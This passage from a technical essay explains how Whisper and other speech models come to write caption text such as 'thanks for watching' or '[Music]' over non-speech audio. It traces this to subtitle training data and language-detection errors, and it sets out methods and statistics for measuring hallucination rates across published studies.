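Suppose a Spanish cooking video has English subtitles. The detector correctly identifies the speech as Spanish, and because the captions are in English, the pair becomes translation data. If the check ran on the whole file, as the order of steps in the paper suggests, every 30-second segment is labeled as translation, including the closing music. The target for that last segment is a Spanish token, a translation token and then "[upbeat music]" and "Subtitles by Anna". Although no program made a mistake, the model is then trained to produce those words as the English translation of music.

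Language-detection errors are a second route by which sound captions can become translation examples. Suppose a recording of rain has the caption "[rain falling]". It contains no speech, but a detector without a "no language" option will still label it with a language. If that label is English, the caption is treated as a transcript, but if it is Latin, the caption is treated as a translation from Latin. Both routes are inferences from the published rule, since outsiders cannot search Whisper's training data for examples.

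Whether the detector could output "no language" depends on how OpenAI built it. Radford and colleagues trained it on *VoxLingua107*, a collection of YouTube speech that Valk and Alumäe (2020) sorted into 107 languages. Valk and Alumäe used software to remove segments that were mostly noise, music or silence. Volunteers who checked a sample marked 7.5% of clips as having no speech, but the researchers used these answers to clean the data and did not add "no speech" as a 108th category. TalTech estimates on its *VoxLingua107* page that, even after cleaning, about 2% of the clips contain no speech or the wrong language, and gives the Yiddish and Latin samples as examples.

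An ordinary classifier trained on these labels gives each language a probability, and the probabilities add up to one:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀₇ = 1

At least one of the language probabilities must be 1/107 or more, so one language always ranks first, even when the audio is rain. A developer can avoid this by rejecting any answer below a threshold or by adding a category for non-speech audio. Radford and colleagues mention neither, though they may have used one. The limitation was common at the time. Nieto, Jin and colleagues (2023) write that earlier work on language detection assumed the possible input languages were known in advance. They propose multi-label training instead, in which each language typically gets a separate yes-or-no score, so all the scores can be low.

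Language detection in Whisper's released code has the same restriction. It sets the probability of every token except the language tokens to zero and picks the most probable language, so it assigns a language even to silence.

English labels are also more likely to survive than labels in other languages. Over rain, the rule discards "[musique]" unless the audio detector happens to return French, but it keeps "[rain falling]" whatever that detector returns, as either transcription or translation. English captions on videos without speech therefore always pass this check, provided the text detector recognises a few bracketed words as English.

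Subtitled films and interviews probably contribute more of these false translations than videos of rain do, because they are far more common. But subtitles written for hearing viewers don't need to describe sounds, so Whisper's translation data may contain fewer sound labels and more translators' credits per hour than its transcription data. Both contain few wordless stretches without captions, which would teach the model to write nothing. The main text of the Whisper paper doesn't state how often the team kept speechless segments, but its list of training settings shows that they were reduced by a factor of ten.

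### English audio filed as Welsh

Radford and colleagues found language detector errors in their translation data. They had supposedly collected 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English captions, which made Welsh the fourth largest language in the translation set, ahead of French, Spanish and Russian. Yet Whisper translated Welsh badly. Its large-v2 model scored 13.0 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation, compared with 32.2 for French and 34.6 for German. When the team inspected the Welsh data, they found that most of it was English speech with English captions. The detector had misclassified the audio as Welsh, so under the rule it counted as translation data.

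Valk and Alumäe had already seen this confusion in their own detector, where classifying English as Welsh was among the most common errors. They blamed the poor quality of their Welsh data. They had found videos by searching for Welsh phrases and checking the language of titles and descriptions, so a video with a Welsh title and an English speaker could get through. OpenAI's detector probably learned the error from such mislabeled clips.

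The rule also concentrates these errors in the translation set. If the detector labels a French video with French captions as Spanish, the languages no longer match and the video is dropped. If it labels an English video with English captions as any other language, the video becomes translation data. Whisper has about 438,000 hours of English transcription data, so a detector that misclassified 1% of a collection that size would add some 4,400 hours of false translations. Most of the 9,000 Welsh hours would be more than 4,500 hours, so an error rate of about 1% would account for the whole problem. Accents could cause more errors. The documentation for SpeechBrain's *lang id voxlingua107 ecapa*, a public detector trained on the same clips, warns that it did poorly in informal tests on speech with a foreign accent.

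English speech with English captions does limited harm as translation data, since it mostly teaches the model to transcribe English when asked to translate it. The language token is a bigger problem because Whisper's training targets for it came from the same detector, so the model learned to label some English speech as Welsh. If a user then asks for a transcript without setting the language, Whisper can pick Welsh and write the transcript in Welsh.

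In *Whisper translates into Welsh*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users complained of Welsh output, and one blamed the mislabelled hours described in the paper. Forum posts cannot establish the cause, but an experiment in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) supports part of this explanation. When researchers altered the encoder's representations so that Whisper picked a different language token, the language of the transcript also changed.

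The Welsh error was easy to notice because few people would expect more Welsh than French on the web. A few hundred hours of music mislabeled as Latin would attract no attention. Radford and colleagues found a broader sign of trouble when they compared the amount of training data for each language with Whisper's performance in it. The amount of data accounted for 83% of the variation between languages in transcription (on logarithmic scales), but only 24% in translation. They suspect that language detection errors partly explain this. They do not mention sound labels, and the comparison could not reveal them.

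### Speech described instead of translated

Some captioners write "(speaking foreign language)" when a character switches languages. In a French film with English subtitles, a scene in German might be captioned only "(speaking German)". Because the detector identifies the film as French and the captions are in English, that note becomes the translation target for all the German dialogue in the scene.

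In an English film, the same note would usually end up in the transcription data, because both the film and its captions are in English. If OpenAI checked the language of each segment separately, a scene in Spanish would count as Spanish audio with English text, and the note would count as its translation. In all these cases, the model trains on foreign speech with an English description as the correct answer.

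The note has an advantage over real translations because its wording is always the same. Suppose 10,000 segments of Spanish speech are so unclear that the model cannot tell them apart, and captioners wrote the note for 300 of them and a different translation for each of the other 9,700. The note is then the most probable complete text, at 3%, while each translation has a probability of 0.01%. If the model picks the most probable token at each step, it might still avoid the note, since far more than 3% of the translations could begin with "I". Beam search compares longer stretches of text, so it is more likely to produce the note. The risk should be greatest for languages that the model translates poorly, because more of the speech is unclear to it.

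A note that the speaker is using a foreign language is useless as a translation. Anyone who turns on a translation system already knows that, and the note leaves out what the speaker said.

OpenAI evidently saw such notes in Whisper's output. Whisper's standard settings block brackets, musical notes and similar symbols, and a comment in the code gives "( SPEAKING FOREIGN LANGUAGE )" as an example of the text this is meant to prevent. Faster-whisper, a reimplementation, lacked the matching default until *Filter out non_speech_tokens in suppressed tokens* (jordimas, 2024) added it in July 2024. Blocking a bracket only forces the decoder to write something else, which may be a correct translation or more invented text.

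A second language can also disappear from the transcript without any note. *CoSE-E* (2026), a test of speech that mixes languages, found that when nobody sets the language, Whisper detects one and translates the rest of the speech into English instead of transcribing it. For mixed Chinese and English, this raised the word error rate by up to 250 percentage points over speech in one language. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* similarly reports that Whisper large-v3 lost the words that were not in the language it had picked. In one of the two datasets, it usually translated them into that language.

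Captions could explain this too. An English documentary with Spanish interviews often has English subtitles for the interviews. If OpenAI checked the language of whole files, the documentary would count as English audio with English captions, and Whisper would train on English translations of Spanish speech as though they were transcripts. Whisper's translations read fluently, so a user who asked for a transcript may not notice that part of it is translated.

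Asking for output in another language can bring back boilerplate even while someone is talking. In *Hallucinated text output when speaking in mixed languages*, a user of a dictation app set the output to Vietnamese, spoke French and got a request in Vietnamese to subscribe to a channel called Lalaschool. The user does not name the model behind the app, but if it was Whisper, the English-caption rule may explain the result. The team dropped French audio with Vietnamese captions, so the model had no proper examples to follow, only Vietnamese boilerplate over audio in which nobody spoke Vietnamese.

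### Subtitled talks as translation data

Academic speech translation depends heavily on TED talks, which come with transcripts and volunteer translations. *Multimodal Machine Translation through Visuals and Speech* (2019) reports translations in up to 116 languages and says that IWSLT, an annual speech translation competition, has used data from the talks since 2011. The best-known collection is MuST-C, which aligns English talks with their transcripts and translations sentence by sentence. *CSTNet* (2020) gives its size as 408 hours and 234,000 sentences for German and 504 hours for Spanish. *Do Slides Help?* (2025) still used MuST-C to train a speech recogniser for conference talks.

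*A High-Quality and Large-Scale Dataset for English-Vietnamese Speech Translation* (2022) notes that both the transcripts and the translated subtitles of TED talks contain labels for audience sounds, such as "(applause)" and "(laugh)". Each label appears in both the source and target languages. For example, a German subtitle file has "(Applaus)" where the English transcript has "(Applause)", which is a correct translation of the text.

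A model's design affects what it learns from these pairs. Many translation systems are cascades, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a second model translates it. If the recogniser writes "(Applause)" over a burst of static, a text translator trained on TED subtitles will correctly translate it as "(Applaus)", and the invented label will look normal to a German reader. A direct model, which goes from audio to translated text in one step, can learn to write "(Applaus)" from the sound of clapping alone. A developer can check a cascade's transcript for labels, but a direct model doesn't need to produce a transcript.

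The way researchers cut the talks into clips also matters. *Synchronous Speech Recognition and Speech-to-Text Translation with Interactive Decoding* (2019) describes a corpus built from TED subtitles, in which each audio clip contains a complete utterance and is matched to its translations by timestamp. A label such as "(Applause)" that falls between two sentences has to be attached to one of them or dropped. If it is attached to a closing "Thank you", the model trains on "Thank you. (Applause)" as a single unit and may add the label when a speaker thanks a silent room. A corpus made only of spoken sentences also has no clips whose correct translation is empty, so a model trained only on that corpus is never trained to output nothing.

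Whether the labels reach the model depends on the preparation recipe, the script that turns downloaded files into training pairs. Two teams can train on the same corpus and get different behaviour if only one of them deletes text in brackets. Deleting the labels from the source text but not from the translation is worse than leaving them in both, because a text translator would then learn to add "(Applaus)" to sentences whose source has no label. A script that deletes only the exact string "(Applause)" may also miss "( Applause )". *The Multilingual TEDx Corpus for Speech Recognition and Translation* (2021) reports that volunteers' notes for non-speech events vary in spacing and punctuation.

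Some teams remove whole talks instead. *English to Central Kurdish Speech Translation* (2026) discarded talks centred on music or performance, which left 1,696. The team marked 467 of these as noisy, mostly TEDx talks with music, wind or animal sounds in the background. Sorting by talk removes the worst cases and gives developers a noisy set for testing, but a clean talk can still end with applause and a label for it in the transcript.

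There is little direct evidence of how these labels affect a trained model. An OWSM model given random noise wrote "(Applause)", with the round brackets used in TED subtitles, but this is a single output, and the model could have learned it from other captions. A better test would be to train the same translation model twice on MuST-C, once with the labels and once without, and then give both versions recordings of applause, music and noise that don't come from the talks.

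### Synthetic voices and live translation

People who need a translation can't check a doubtful line by replaying the recording, as they could with a transcript in their own language. If an English listener at a Japanese lecture gets "thanks for watching" during a pause, they can't tell from the sound that the lecturer didn't say it. A misplaced "thank you" could change how a listener understands a negotiation or a medical appointment.

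Many systems also read the translation aloud in a synthetic voice. On screen, brackets show that "[Music]" is a description. A voice that skips punctuation says "music" in the same tone as the sentences around it, and the listener will assume that the speaker used the word. In a cascade, the recogniser can generate the label, the translator can put it into the listener's language, and the synthesiser can drop the brackets that marked it as a label. Developers therefore have to deal with labels before the text reaches the synthesiser.

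Live translation adds time pressure. Suppose a system translates every two seconds and an audience claps for six. At the first deadline, the system has only two seconds of sharp, irregular noise, possibly covering the end of a word. Waiting would make it clearer that the noise is applause, but would delay the translation of anything the speaker says next. A system that shows text can correct a mistake when more audio arrives, but one that speaks has already said the wrong word and can only carry on or interrupt itself with a correction.

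Whisper's input always covers 30 seconds, so a program that gives it two seconds of sound has to fill the other 28 with silence or earlier audio. Filling with silence makes most of the input non-speech even when someone is talking. Keeping earlier audio and text provides context but lets a mistake persist. In *While dictating, Whisper suddenly translates*, a user transcribing a two-hour Korean recording found that the output switched to English after a silence and some spoken numbers, although the task was set to transcription and the language to Korean. Half of Whisper's training examples included the preceding text as context, so a little English may have got into the text at the silence and led the model to continue in English.

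### Evidence on current translation systems

Rates measured for transcription can't be assumed to hold for translation. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* cites tests by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 returned text for 40.3% of non-speech inputs, but those tests were of speech recognition. With the translation token, the decoder draws on English subtitles for foreign video instead of captions in the programme's language. The rate could be higher or lower, and the mix of credits and sound labels could also differ. Running the same clips with each task token would settle this for Whisper, and repeating the translation run with several language settings would show whether a clip of rain gets different words with the language set to Latin than with Spanish.

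Developers can ask newer audio models in ordinary language to describe or translate a recording. *MECAT* (2025), a test of how well such models understand audio, includes their descriptions of the speech in two clips that had none. For the first clip, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B reported someone saying "I'm gonna be a daddy", Step-audio-2-mini reported "Oh no, I'm sorry", and MiMo-Audio-Instruct reported a man saying "Thank you". Qwen3-Omni-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech in either clip.

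Two clips are not enough to rank the models or to estimate a hallucination rate for any of them. The models were also asked for descriptions, and asking a model to describe speech may make it more likely to report some. Asking for a translation also presumes speech, so a developer should test that instruction on non-speech audio even if the model passed the description test. The invented lines in *MECAT* are ordinary spoken sentences without brackets or credits, so a filter that looks for caption text would miss them, and a synthetic voice would read them out as the speaker's own words.

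## Measuring what a model writes for non-speech audio

A developer can measure invented text by running the model on recordings in which nobody speaks, where any words it writes are invented. The result is the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = non-speech clips for which the model returns text ÷ all non-speech clips

Published rates at which Whisper large-v3 writes text for non-speech audio range from about 12% to 100%. Researchers have used different clips, decoder settings and definitions of text, and each of these can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

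### Why word error rate fails without speech

Word error rate is the usual measure of a speech recogniser:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of words the model substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. For a clip of rain, N is zero, so the formula divides by zero and has no value, whether the model writes "thanks for watching" or correctly writes nothing. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with the insertion error rate, which counts only added words, so they instead recorded whether the model wrote any text for each clip.

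Mixing speech and non-speech clips makes the WER computable but hard to interpret, because it then depends on how many non-speech clips the developer includes. For example, a model that makes 60 errors in speech clips containing 2,000 words has a WER of 3%. If the developer adds 100 clips of rain and the model writes "thank you" for 40 of them, the 80 extra words raise the WER to 7%. With 200 clips of rain and "thank you" written at the same rate, the WER would be 11%.

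Barański and colleagues added other sounds before or after speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly without them, and the WER was 104.8%. Whisper made more errors than there were words in the speech, but the WER doesn't measure how many files were affected, because one long loop can add hundreds of words.

### Choosing the clips

Most researchers start from public sound collections. Besides UrbanSound8K and ESC-50, they use FSD50K, a larger human-labeled collection, and AudioSet, which consists mainly of ten-second YouTube clips. Collections made for speech recognition are a poor source. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for two failures: Whisper repeating a token at least six times, or writing words where a voice activity detector found no speech. He found such failures in 54.70% of the AudioSet clips but only 0.41% of those from GigaSpeech, although GigaSpeech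 also draws on YouTube. Its makers had cut the recordings to the parts with speech, which removed most of the audio that causes these failures.

The next step is to remove clips with voices, since a model that transcribes a passer-by hasn't invented anything. Researchers usually rely on the labels that come with a collection, but they differ in which labels they exclude. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, dropped every FSD50K clip with a speech, music or human label, which left 3,463. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports 8,621 after removing speech, vocals and music, and Barański and colleagues kept 29,074. The teams may have started from different parts of the collection, but their non-speech subsets of FSD50K are clearly different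 tests.

Labels also miss some voices and music. Barański and colleagues say they removed all of both, yet they list 8,733 files from UrbanSound8K, which has 8,732 clips. Their filter apparently removed nothing from it, although its classes include street music and children playing. Someone should therefore listen to a random sample of the final set. Checking only the clips that produced text would leave voices among the clips that didn't, which would make the rate slightly too low.

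Excluding music makes a test less useful for studying captions, because credits and sign-offs usually appear during closing music. A test for a system that will process video needs instrumental music that someone has checked for singing. Zolkepli used 600 clips from the Free Music Archive. He describes checking his FSD50K clips for voices but doesn't describe checking the music, so some of the text Whisper wrote for the music could be lyrics.

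Test clips should also vary in loudness and length. Barański and colleagues generated white and pink noise from 0.1 to 30 seconds long, at volumes from −30 to −2 dBFS (decibels below the loudest level a digital file can hold), along with silent files of the same lengths. A file of pure zeros is artificial silence, since a microphone in an empty room always records some hiss. Zolkepli's 42 "silence" clips are room tone at six noise levels and seven lengths. A developer should test both kinds of silence and report the results separately.

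A measured failure rate depends on how the clips were selected as well as what they contain. Zolkepli reports that Whisper wrote words for essentially all of 4,421 real recordings without speech. But he had collected those clips because a model failed on them, so the figure doesn't measure how often Whisper fails on ordinary recordings. Clips like these are useful for checking whether a fix works. To estimate how often a model will fail in use, a developer needs a random sample of pauses, hold music and background noise from the recordings the system will process.

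The test also needs some speech, because a model that never writes anything would have a hallucination rate of zero. The speech needs to include phrases that models often invent, to expose a model that has learned to delete them even when someone says them. Zolkepli took phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching", and had speech synthesisers say them in 83 languages. Whisper large-v3 recovered 69.8% of the 6,267 test phrases, though synthetic voices and short clips make this a hard test.

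### Fixing the decoder settings

The same model can give very different results on the same clips depending on the language setting, the beam size, the temperature (how randomly the decoder chooses tokens), the threshold for the no-speech probability, and whether the model uses earlier text as context. When Barański and colleagues raised the beam size from 1 to 5 in a test with speech and noise that did not overlap, the share of files with detected inventions rose from 19.5% to 28.2%.

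The no-speech threshold has a larger effect. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* discards the text for a clip whenever the no-speech probability exceeds the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased Whisper large-v3's hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K from 72.55% to 89.50%. The same change lowered the WER on audiobook speech only from 4.15% to 4.03%, so a developer who tested only speech would see little difference between the two thresholds.

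The software that runs the model matters for the same reason. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for serving models to many users, lacks Whisper's no-speech threshold and its other checks on doubtful output, so a rate measured with OpenAI's code would not apply to a product built on vLLM. It is safest to test the exact software and settings that users will get, and to publish the version numbers with the result.

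### What counts as text

A model may respond to non-speech audio with only a full stop, so how often it writes anything and how often it writes words are both useful to know. Whisper large-v3 returned something for every non-speech clip that Zolkepli built for his benchmark, but it wrote words for only 61.9% of the room tone clips, compared with 97.0% of the music clips. A stray full stop won't mislead a reader, but it could trigger a program that treats any non-empty transcript as speech.

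In Zolkepli's figures for the three OpenAI models, the choice of rule changes the rate by at most a factor of 1.7, from 59.5% to 100%. He also writes that published rates for the same model and audio differ more than tenfold depending on which rule the researchers chose. His figures don't support that, so the larger differences in the literature must have other causes as well.

Rules about brackets matter more for sound labels. In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) delete event tags, punctuation and digits from the output, then count a clip as an error if any letter remains, so "(Applause)" written over static does not count as one. The deletions made no difference for 13 of their 15 models, but they lowered the rate by 6.67 percentage points for OWSM, the open reproduction of Whisper's approach. Some of that drop may not come from sound labels, because the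 same step also removes output in the wrong script and output made only of numbers. Before counting, Barański and colleagues used OpenAI's basic text normaliser, which also deletes anything in square or round brackets.

A developer who wants to know about caption text should therefore save the raw output and count it before any clean-up. The next step is to sort it. Loops come first, because "thank you thank you thank you" is both a loop and an ordinary phrase. The developer can collapse the repetition, note that it occurred, and then put the remaining phrase into one of these groups:

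- sound labels, which someone should compare with the actual sound
- caption boilerplate
- fillers and everyday phrases, such as "so" and "thank you"
- anything else, including whole invented sentences

The amount of invented text needs its own measure because a hallucination rate counts "so" and a paragraph of dialogue equally. Wang and colleagues found that 8.5% of Whisper's hallucinations on UrbanSound8K were longer than five tokens. Borodin and colleagues measured 32.5 invented words per minute of non-speech audio for the unmodified Whisper small model.

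### Putting an interval around the rate

Suppose a model returns text for 40 of 200 clips. The measured rate is 20%, but another 200 clips of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty comes from the limited number of clips. Borodin and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which also works for rates near 0% and 100%:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

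Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of clips and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.2 and n = 200, the first two terms add up to 0.2096, the part after the ± is 0.0563, and the divisor is 1.0192. The interval runs from 15.0% to 26.1%.

If a model writes nothing for all 200 clips, the interval for its true rate is 0% to 1.9%. Zolkepli's 61.9% for Whisper large-v3 on room tone comes from 42 clips, which gives an interval of about 47% to 75%. That test is too small to show whether large-v3 is worse on room tone than the turbo version, which wrote words for 59.5% of clips. A developer needs about 1,500 clips to narrow the interval around a rate of 20% to two percentage points either way.

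The formula assumes that the clips are independent. If someone cuts ten clips from one recording of an air conditioner, the model will probably treat them alike, so the real uncertainty is greater than the formula gives. Taking one clip per recording avoids this problem. The interval also doesn't measure how well the clips represent audio from a call centre or a film archive.

When two models run on the same clips, comparing their intervals ignores which clips each model failed on. Suppose model A writes text for 40 of the 200 clips and model B for 28, and their intervals overlap. If 25 clips are common to both sets, A failed alone on 15 and B failed alone on three. McNemar's test, which Borodin and colleagues use for such comparisons, counts only these 18 clips. If the models were equally likely to fail alone, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3, in either direction, would occur less than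 1% of the time, so model B is very probably better.

### Whisper's output in the largest test

Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files, with the language set to English and the temperature at zero. Whisper returned text for 121,378 of them, or 40.3%. AudioSet supplied 253,278 of the files, so the result mostly reflects short clips from YouTube.

A few phrases made up much of the output. The table below sorts the 15 most common by wording, after the team collapsed loops. The percentages are shares of the outputs that contained text, not of all files.

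| Group | Phrases | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fillers and everyday phrases | thank you (24.76%), so (3.80%), the (2.50%), you (2.24%), oh (1.83%) and six others | 39.2% |
| Caption boilerplate | thanks for watching (10.32%), thank you for watching (2.58%), subtitles by the amara org community (0.46%) | 13.4% |
| Imitated sounds | meow (0.48%) | 0.5% |
| All other text | About 41,200 different outputs | 47.0% |

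Whisper wrote "thank you" for about one file in ten and "thanks for watching" for about one in 24. Phrases that clearly come from videos were a minority, though their share might have been higher if the test had included closing music. Nearly 40,000 outputs appeared only once. Loops occurred in 9.1% of the outputs.

For a second experiment, the team took 200 of the files and cut or joined them to fixed lengths.

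| Length | Files with text | Loops, as a share of outputs | Outputs among the 30 most common phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5% | 18.5% | 76.7% |
| 1 second | 52.1% | 0.7% | 84.2% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 3.4% | 47.1% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 4.8% | 47.5% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 9.6% | 84.6% |

Whisper wrote the most text for very short and very long clips, and most of it was stock phrases. The wording also changed with clip length. Only 18% to 31% of the outputs repeated what Whisper had written for the original file, so the type of sound alone does not determine the phrase.

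The low rate of 11.6% at ten seconds conflicts with the team's next experiment, in which 8,272 ten-second AudioSet clips produced text about 41% of the time (a rate implied by the figures for the separate sound categories). The 200 files were also unusually likely to produce text, with a rate of 70.5% at their original length compared with 40.3% for the whole collection. And because the team joined files to reach the longer durations, a 30-second clip could contain several sounds with abrupt changes between them. The experiment is good evidence that length matters, but a developer should not expect to get 11.6% by cutting recordings into ten-second pieces.

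The differences between types of sound were smaller. Whisper wrote text for 48.9% of clips whose source was ambiguous, 44.2% of natural sounds, 40.2% of animal sounds, 39.4% of sounds made by objects and 31.4% of background environments. With 1,642 ambiguous clips and 561 background clips, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance, although Barański and colleagues call the categories rather similar. The rate for human sounds other than voices was 36.7%, but this comes from only 90 clips, so its confidence interval runs from 27% to 47%. Animal sounds also produced loops about twice as often as most other categories.

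### Noise and silence added to speech

Most recordings contain both speech and gaps. To imitate them, Barański and colleagues took 80 speech recordings, averaging ten seconds, that Whisper transcribed correctly. They added a non-speech sound before the speech, after it or on both sides. In half of the tests, noise also overlapped the speech. Combining every speech recording with every sound gave them 416,000 files.

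The correct transcripts now contained words, so the team could not count every output as invented. They counted a file if the model's output looped or contained a phrase from their list of common inventions. This method misses any invented sentence that appears only once, so the results are not comparable with the 40.3% from clips without speech.

| Length of added sound | Detected, no overlap | Detected, noise over speech |
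|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 second | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| 20 seconds | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% | 46.1% |

Adding a long stretch of sound beside the speech raised the rate a great deal, but noise over the speech had little effect. The rate rose noticeably once files exceeded Whisper's 30-second window. Barański and colleagues suspect that the extra rules Whisper uses to move through longer recordings caused this rise. The experiment does not separate the effect of those rules from the effect of more non-speech audio, because adding more sound also makes the file longer.

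The team then replaced the added sounds with silence, which gave 960 files. They detected inventions in 17.1% of these, compared with 21.1% for added sounds. Among the files with detected inventions, 67.5% of those with silence contained a listed phrase, compared with 21.6% of those with added sounds. Looping was more common with added sounds, at 80.3% compared with 34.1% for silence.

The output looped for 5.8% of the silent files, about 56 of the 960. The team detected inventions of any kind in 17.1% of the files, and 34.1% of those looped. Summaries of the paper sometimes mistakenly give 34.1% as the share of all silent files that looped.

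### Why published rates for Whisper large-v3 differ

The table compares rates for the unmodified large-v3 model. *AURA* (2026), a paper on reducing invented text by editing the model's internal activations, reports a second measurement on UrbanSound8K, made without the projection paper's filter.

| Source | Non-speech audio | Settings | What counts as text | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | UrbanSound8K, 8,732 clips | No-speech threshold not stated | Any output | 99.97% |
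| *AURA* | UrbanSound8K | Unmodified model | Any output; output left after normalisation | 98.00%; 89.18% |
| *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* | UrbanSound8K; ESC-50, 800 clips; FSD50K, 8,621 clips | Text discarded if the no-speech probability exceeds 0.6 | Any output that remains | 76.08%; 44.25%; 21.35% |
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 files, mostly AudioSet | English, temperature zero, other settings at their defaults | Letters or numbers after normalisation | 40.3% |
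| Zolkepli | Room tone, 42 clips; music, 600; other sounds from FSD50K, 1,168 | Most probable token each time, no fixed language, no retries at higher temperatures | Words | 61.9%; 97.0%; 89.9% |
| Zolkepli | The same clips | The same settings | Any output | 100% for each |

On UrbanSound8K, the no-speech threshold probably explains most of the gap between 99.97% and 76.08%. Both figures count any output, but the higher one includes text that the filter would have removed. Raising the threshold to 0.9, which weakens the filter, increased the lower figure to 89.50%, and removing the filter would presumably increase it further. The two *AURA* figures show the effect of the counting rule, since normalisation alone lowered the rate by nearly nine points.

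Tests on smaller models provide stronger evidence for the threshold. Borodin and colleagues found that Whisper small wrote words for 96.2% of 630 non-speech clips. When they discarded clips with a high no-speech probability, the rate fell to 4.3%, at a threshold that rejected no more than 10% of their speech clips. They chose that threshold using the same clips, so it might do less well on new ones, but differences in test audio can't explain the drop.

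The threshold may also explain why Barański and colleagues got 40.3% while Zolkepli got 89.9% on ordinary sounds. Barański and colleagues kept OpenAI's default settings, which include a check for silence. Zolkepli does not mention one in his settings. The clips also differ, so this explanation is less certain than the one for UrbanSound8K.

The 21.35% figure for FSD50K may be unreliable. The projection paper gives the same figure for Whisper small on that collection, which may be a copying error. In the same paper's threshold test, the rate for large-v3 rises slightly, to 21.43%, when the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The rate should not rise, because a lower threshold should discard at least as much text.

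These differences make remedies hard to compare. The projection paper compares its rate of 2.74% on UrbanSound8K with the 15.51% reported for Calm-Whisper, a retrained version of Whisper. But the rate for unmodified Whisper was 76.08% in the projection paper's tests and 99.97% in the Calm-Whisper tests. To find out which remedy works better, researchers would need to test both with the same filter and counting rule.

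### Measured rates for other models

Like Whisper, other models with a decoder write text for non-speech audio. Borodin and colleagues measured a rate of 79.3% for NVIDIA's Canary-1B and 90.7% for OWSM v3.1 on clips from their collection of synthetic silence, noise, music and everyday sounds. Whisper small reached 91.7% on 300 other clips, which they set aside until they had finalized their methods. Models that align text directly with the audio, including CTC models, usually wrote short fragments instead of fluent sentences.

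Borodin and colleagues tested six Whisper models and found that the rate of invented text did not fall steadily as WER improved. On UrbanSound8K with a threshold of 0.6, the projection paper reports rates of 12.33% for the small model, 14.52% for medium and 76.08% for large-v3. Someone who upgraded from small to large-v3 for better transcripts of difficult speech could get far more invented text during pauses.

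Text translators can add words as well. Borodin and colleagues gave two of them input with nothing to translate: empty strings, spaces, punctuation and random characters. NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages, returned words for 27.5% of these inputs, and MarianMT returned words for 7.0%. In a cascade, the translator could produce a sentence even when the recogniser correctly returns nothing, and testing the recogniser alone would miss this. A developer can avoid the empty-string case by not sending empty transcripts to the translator.

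Tests published in 2026 include newer recognisers, but mostly on speech. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a recent model from Alibaba, has hallucination rates of 0.014% on English speech and 0.345% on speech that mixes languages. These rates are much lower than Whisper's, but they don't measure what the model would write for non-speech audio such as hold music.

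*HALAS* (2026) tested recent recognisers on much harder speech. Human annotators marked invented text in 21.4% to 43.8% of the utterances, depending on the model. Differences in the recordings explain much of the large gap between these figures and those for Qwen3-ASR, so the two papers can't be used to rank the models. Neither paper gives a rate for non-speech clips, and the 2026 papers that do mostly test models from 2025 or earlier. Those results are still relevant because developers use the older models heavily. Zolkepli puts downloads of Whisper large-v3 at about 4.6 million a month.

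### Examples from audio-language models and Chirp

For many newer systems, the published evidence consists of individual outputs, which show that a model can invent speech but not how often it does.

MiMo-Audio reported a "Thank you" in one of the two silent clips in *MECAT*, and Audio Flamingo 3 did so in both. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported no speech. Of the newer models, Gemini 3 Flash described a man talking in the first clip and a voice counting "uno, dos, tres" in the second, and Gemini 3 Pro described a dramatic monologue in the second. Yet both Gemini 3 models scored higher than the 2.5 models at describing real speech in the same benchmark.

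*HalluAudio* (2026), another benchmark for audio-language models, includes some answers closer to caption text. It asked several models what the speaker said in a recording with no intelligible speech. Phi-4-Multimodal answered "and subscribe for more videos!", and MiMo-Audio answered "Thank you for watching!". GPT-4o-Audio-Preview produced a sentence about rising tuition costs. Step-Audio-2-Mini correctly answered that there was white noise.

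Phrases about subscribing and watching suggest that these models, like Whisper, learned from the text or speech of web videos. The wording of the question may also have mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed both *MECAT* examples but invented a sentence about a movie here, though the cause is unclear because both the recordings and the questions differed. A better test would give each model the same few hundred clips with several instructions, including one that says the recording may contain no speech, and report how often the model invents speech under each instruction.

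A change of version can also alter how a commercial recogniser handles music. The GDELT Project's *Comparing GCP's Chirp & Chirp 2 ASR Models* tests two Google models on a three-minute clip from Belarusian television, mostly a montage with music and on-screen text. Chirp skipped the music and transcribed the speech around it, while Chirp 2 wrote Russian phrases meaning "I don't know" and "I can't" for the music, each repeated dozens of times. Chirp 2 also left out the first few words of a later sentence that Chirp transcribed in full, so counting only the invented phrases would miss some of the errors.

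The GDELT Project says it saw similar repetition from Chirp 2 over six months of comparisons, which makes a single unlucky clip a less likely explanation. It does not report how many clips it tested or how many failed, so its observations do not provide a hallucination rate for Chirp 2. They are still a good reason to repeat a non-speech test whenever a supplier changes its model.

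## Finding and removing unspoken text in caption data

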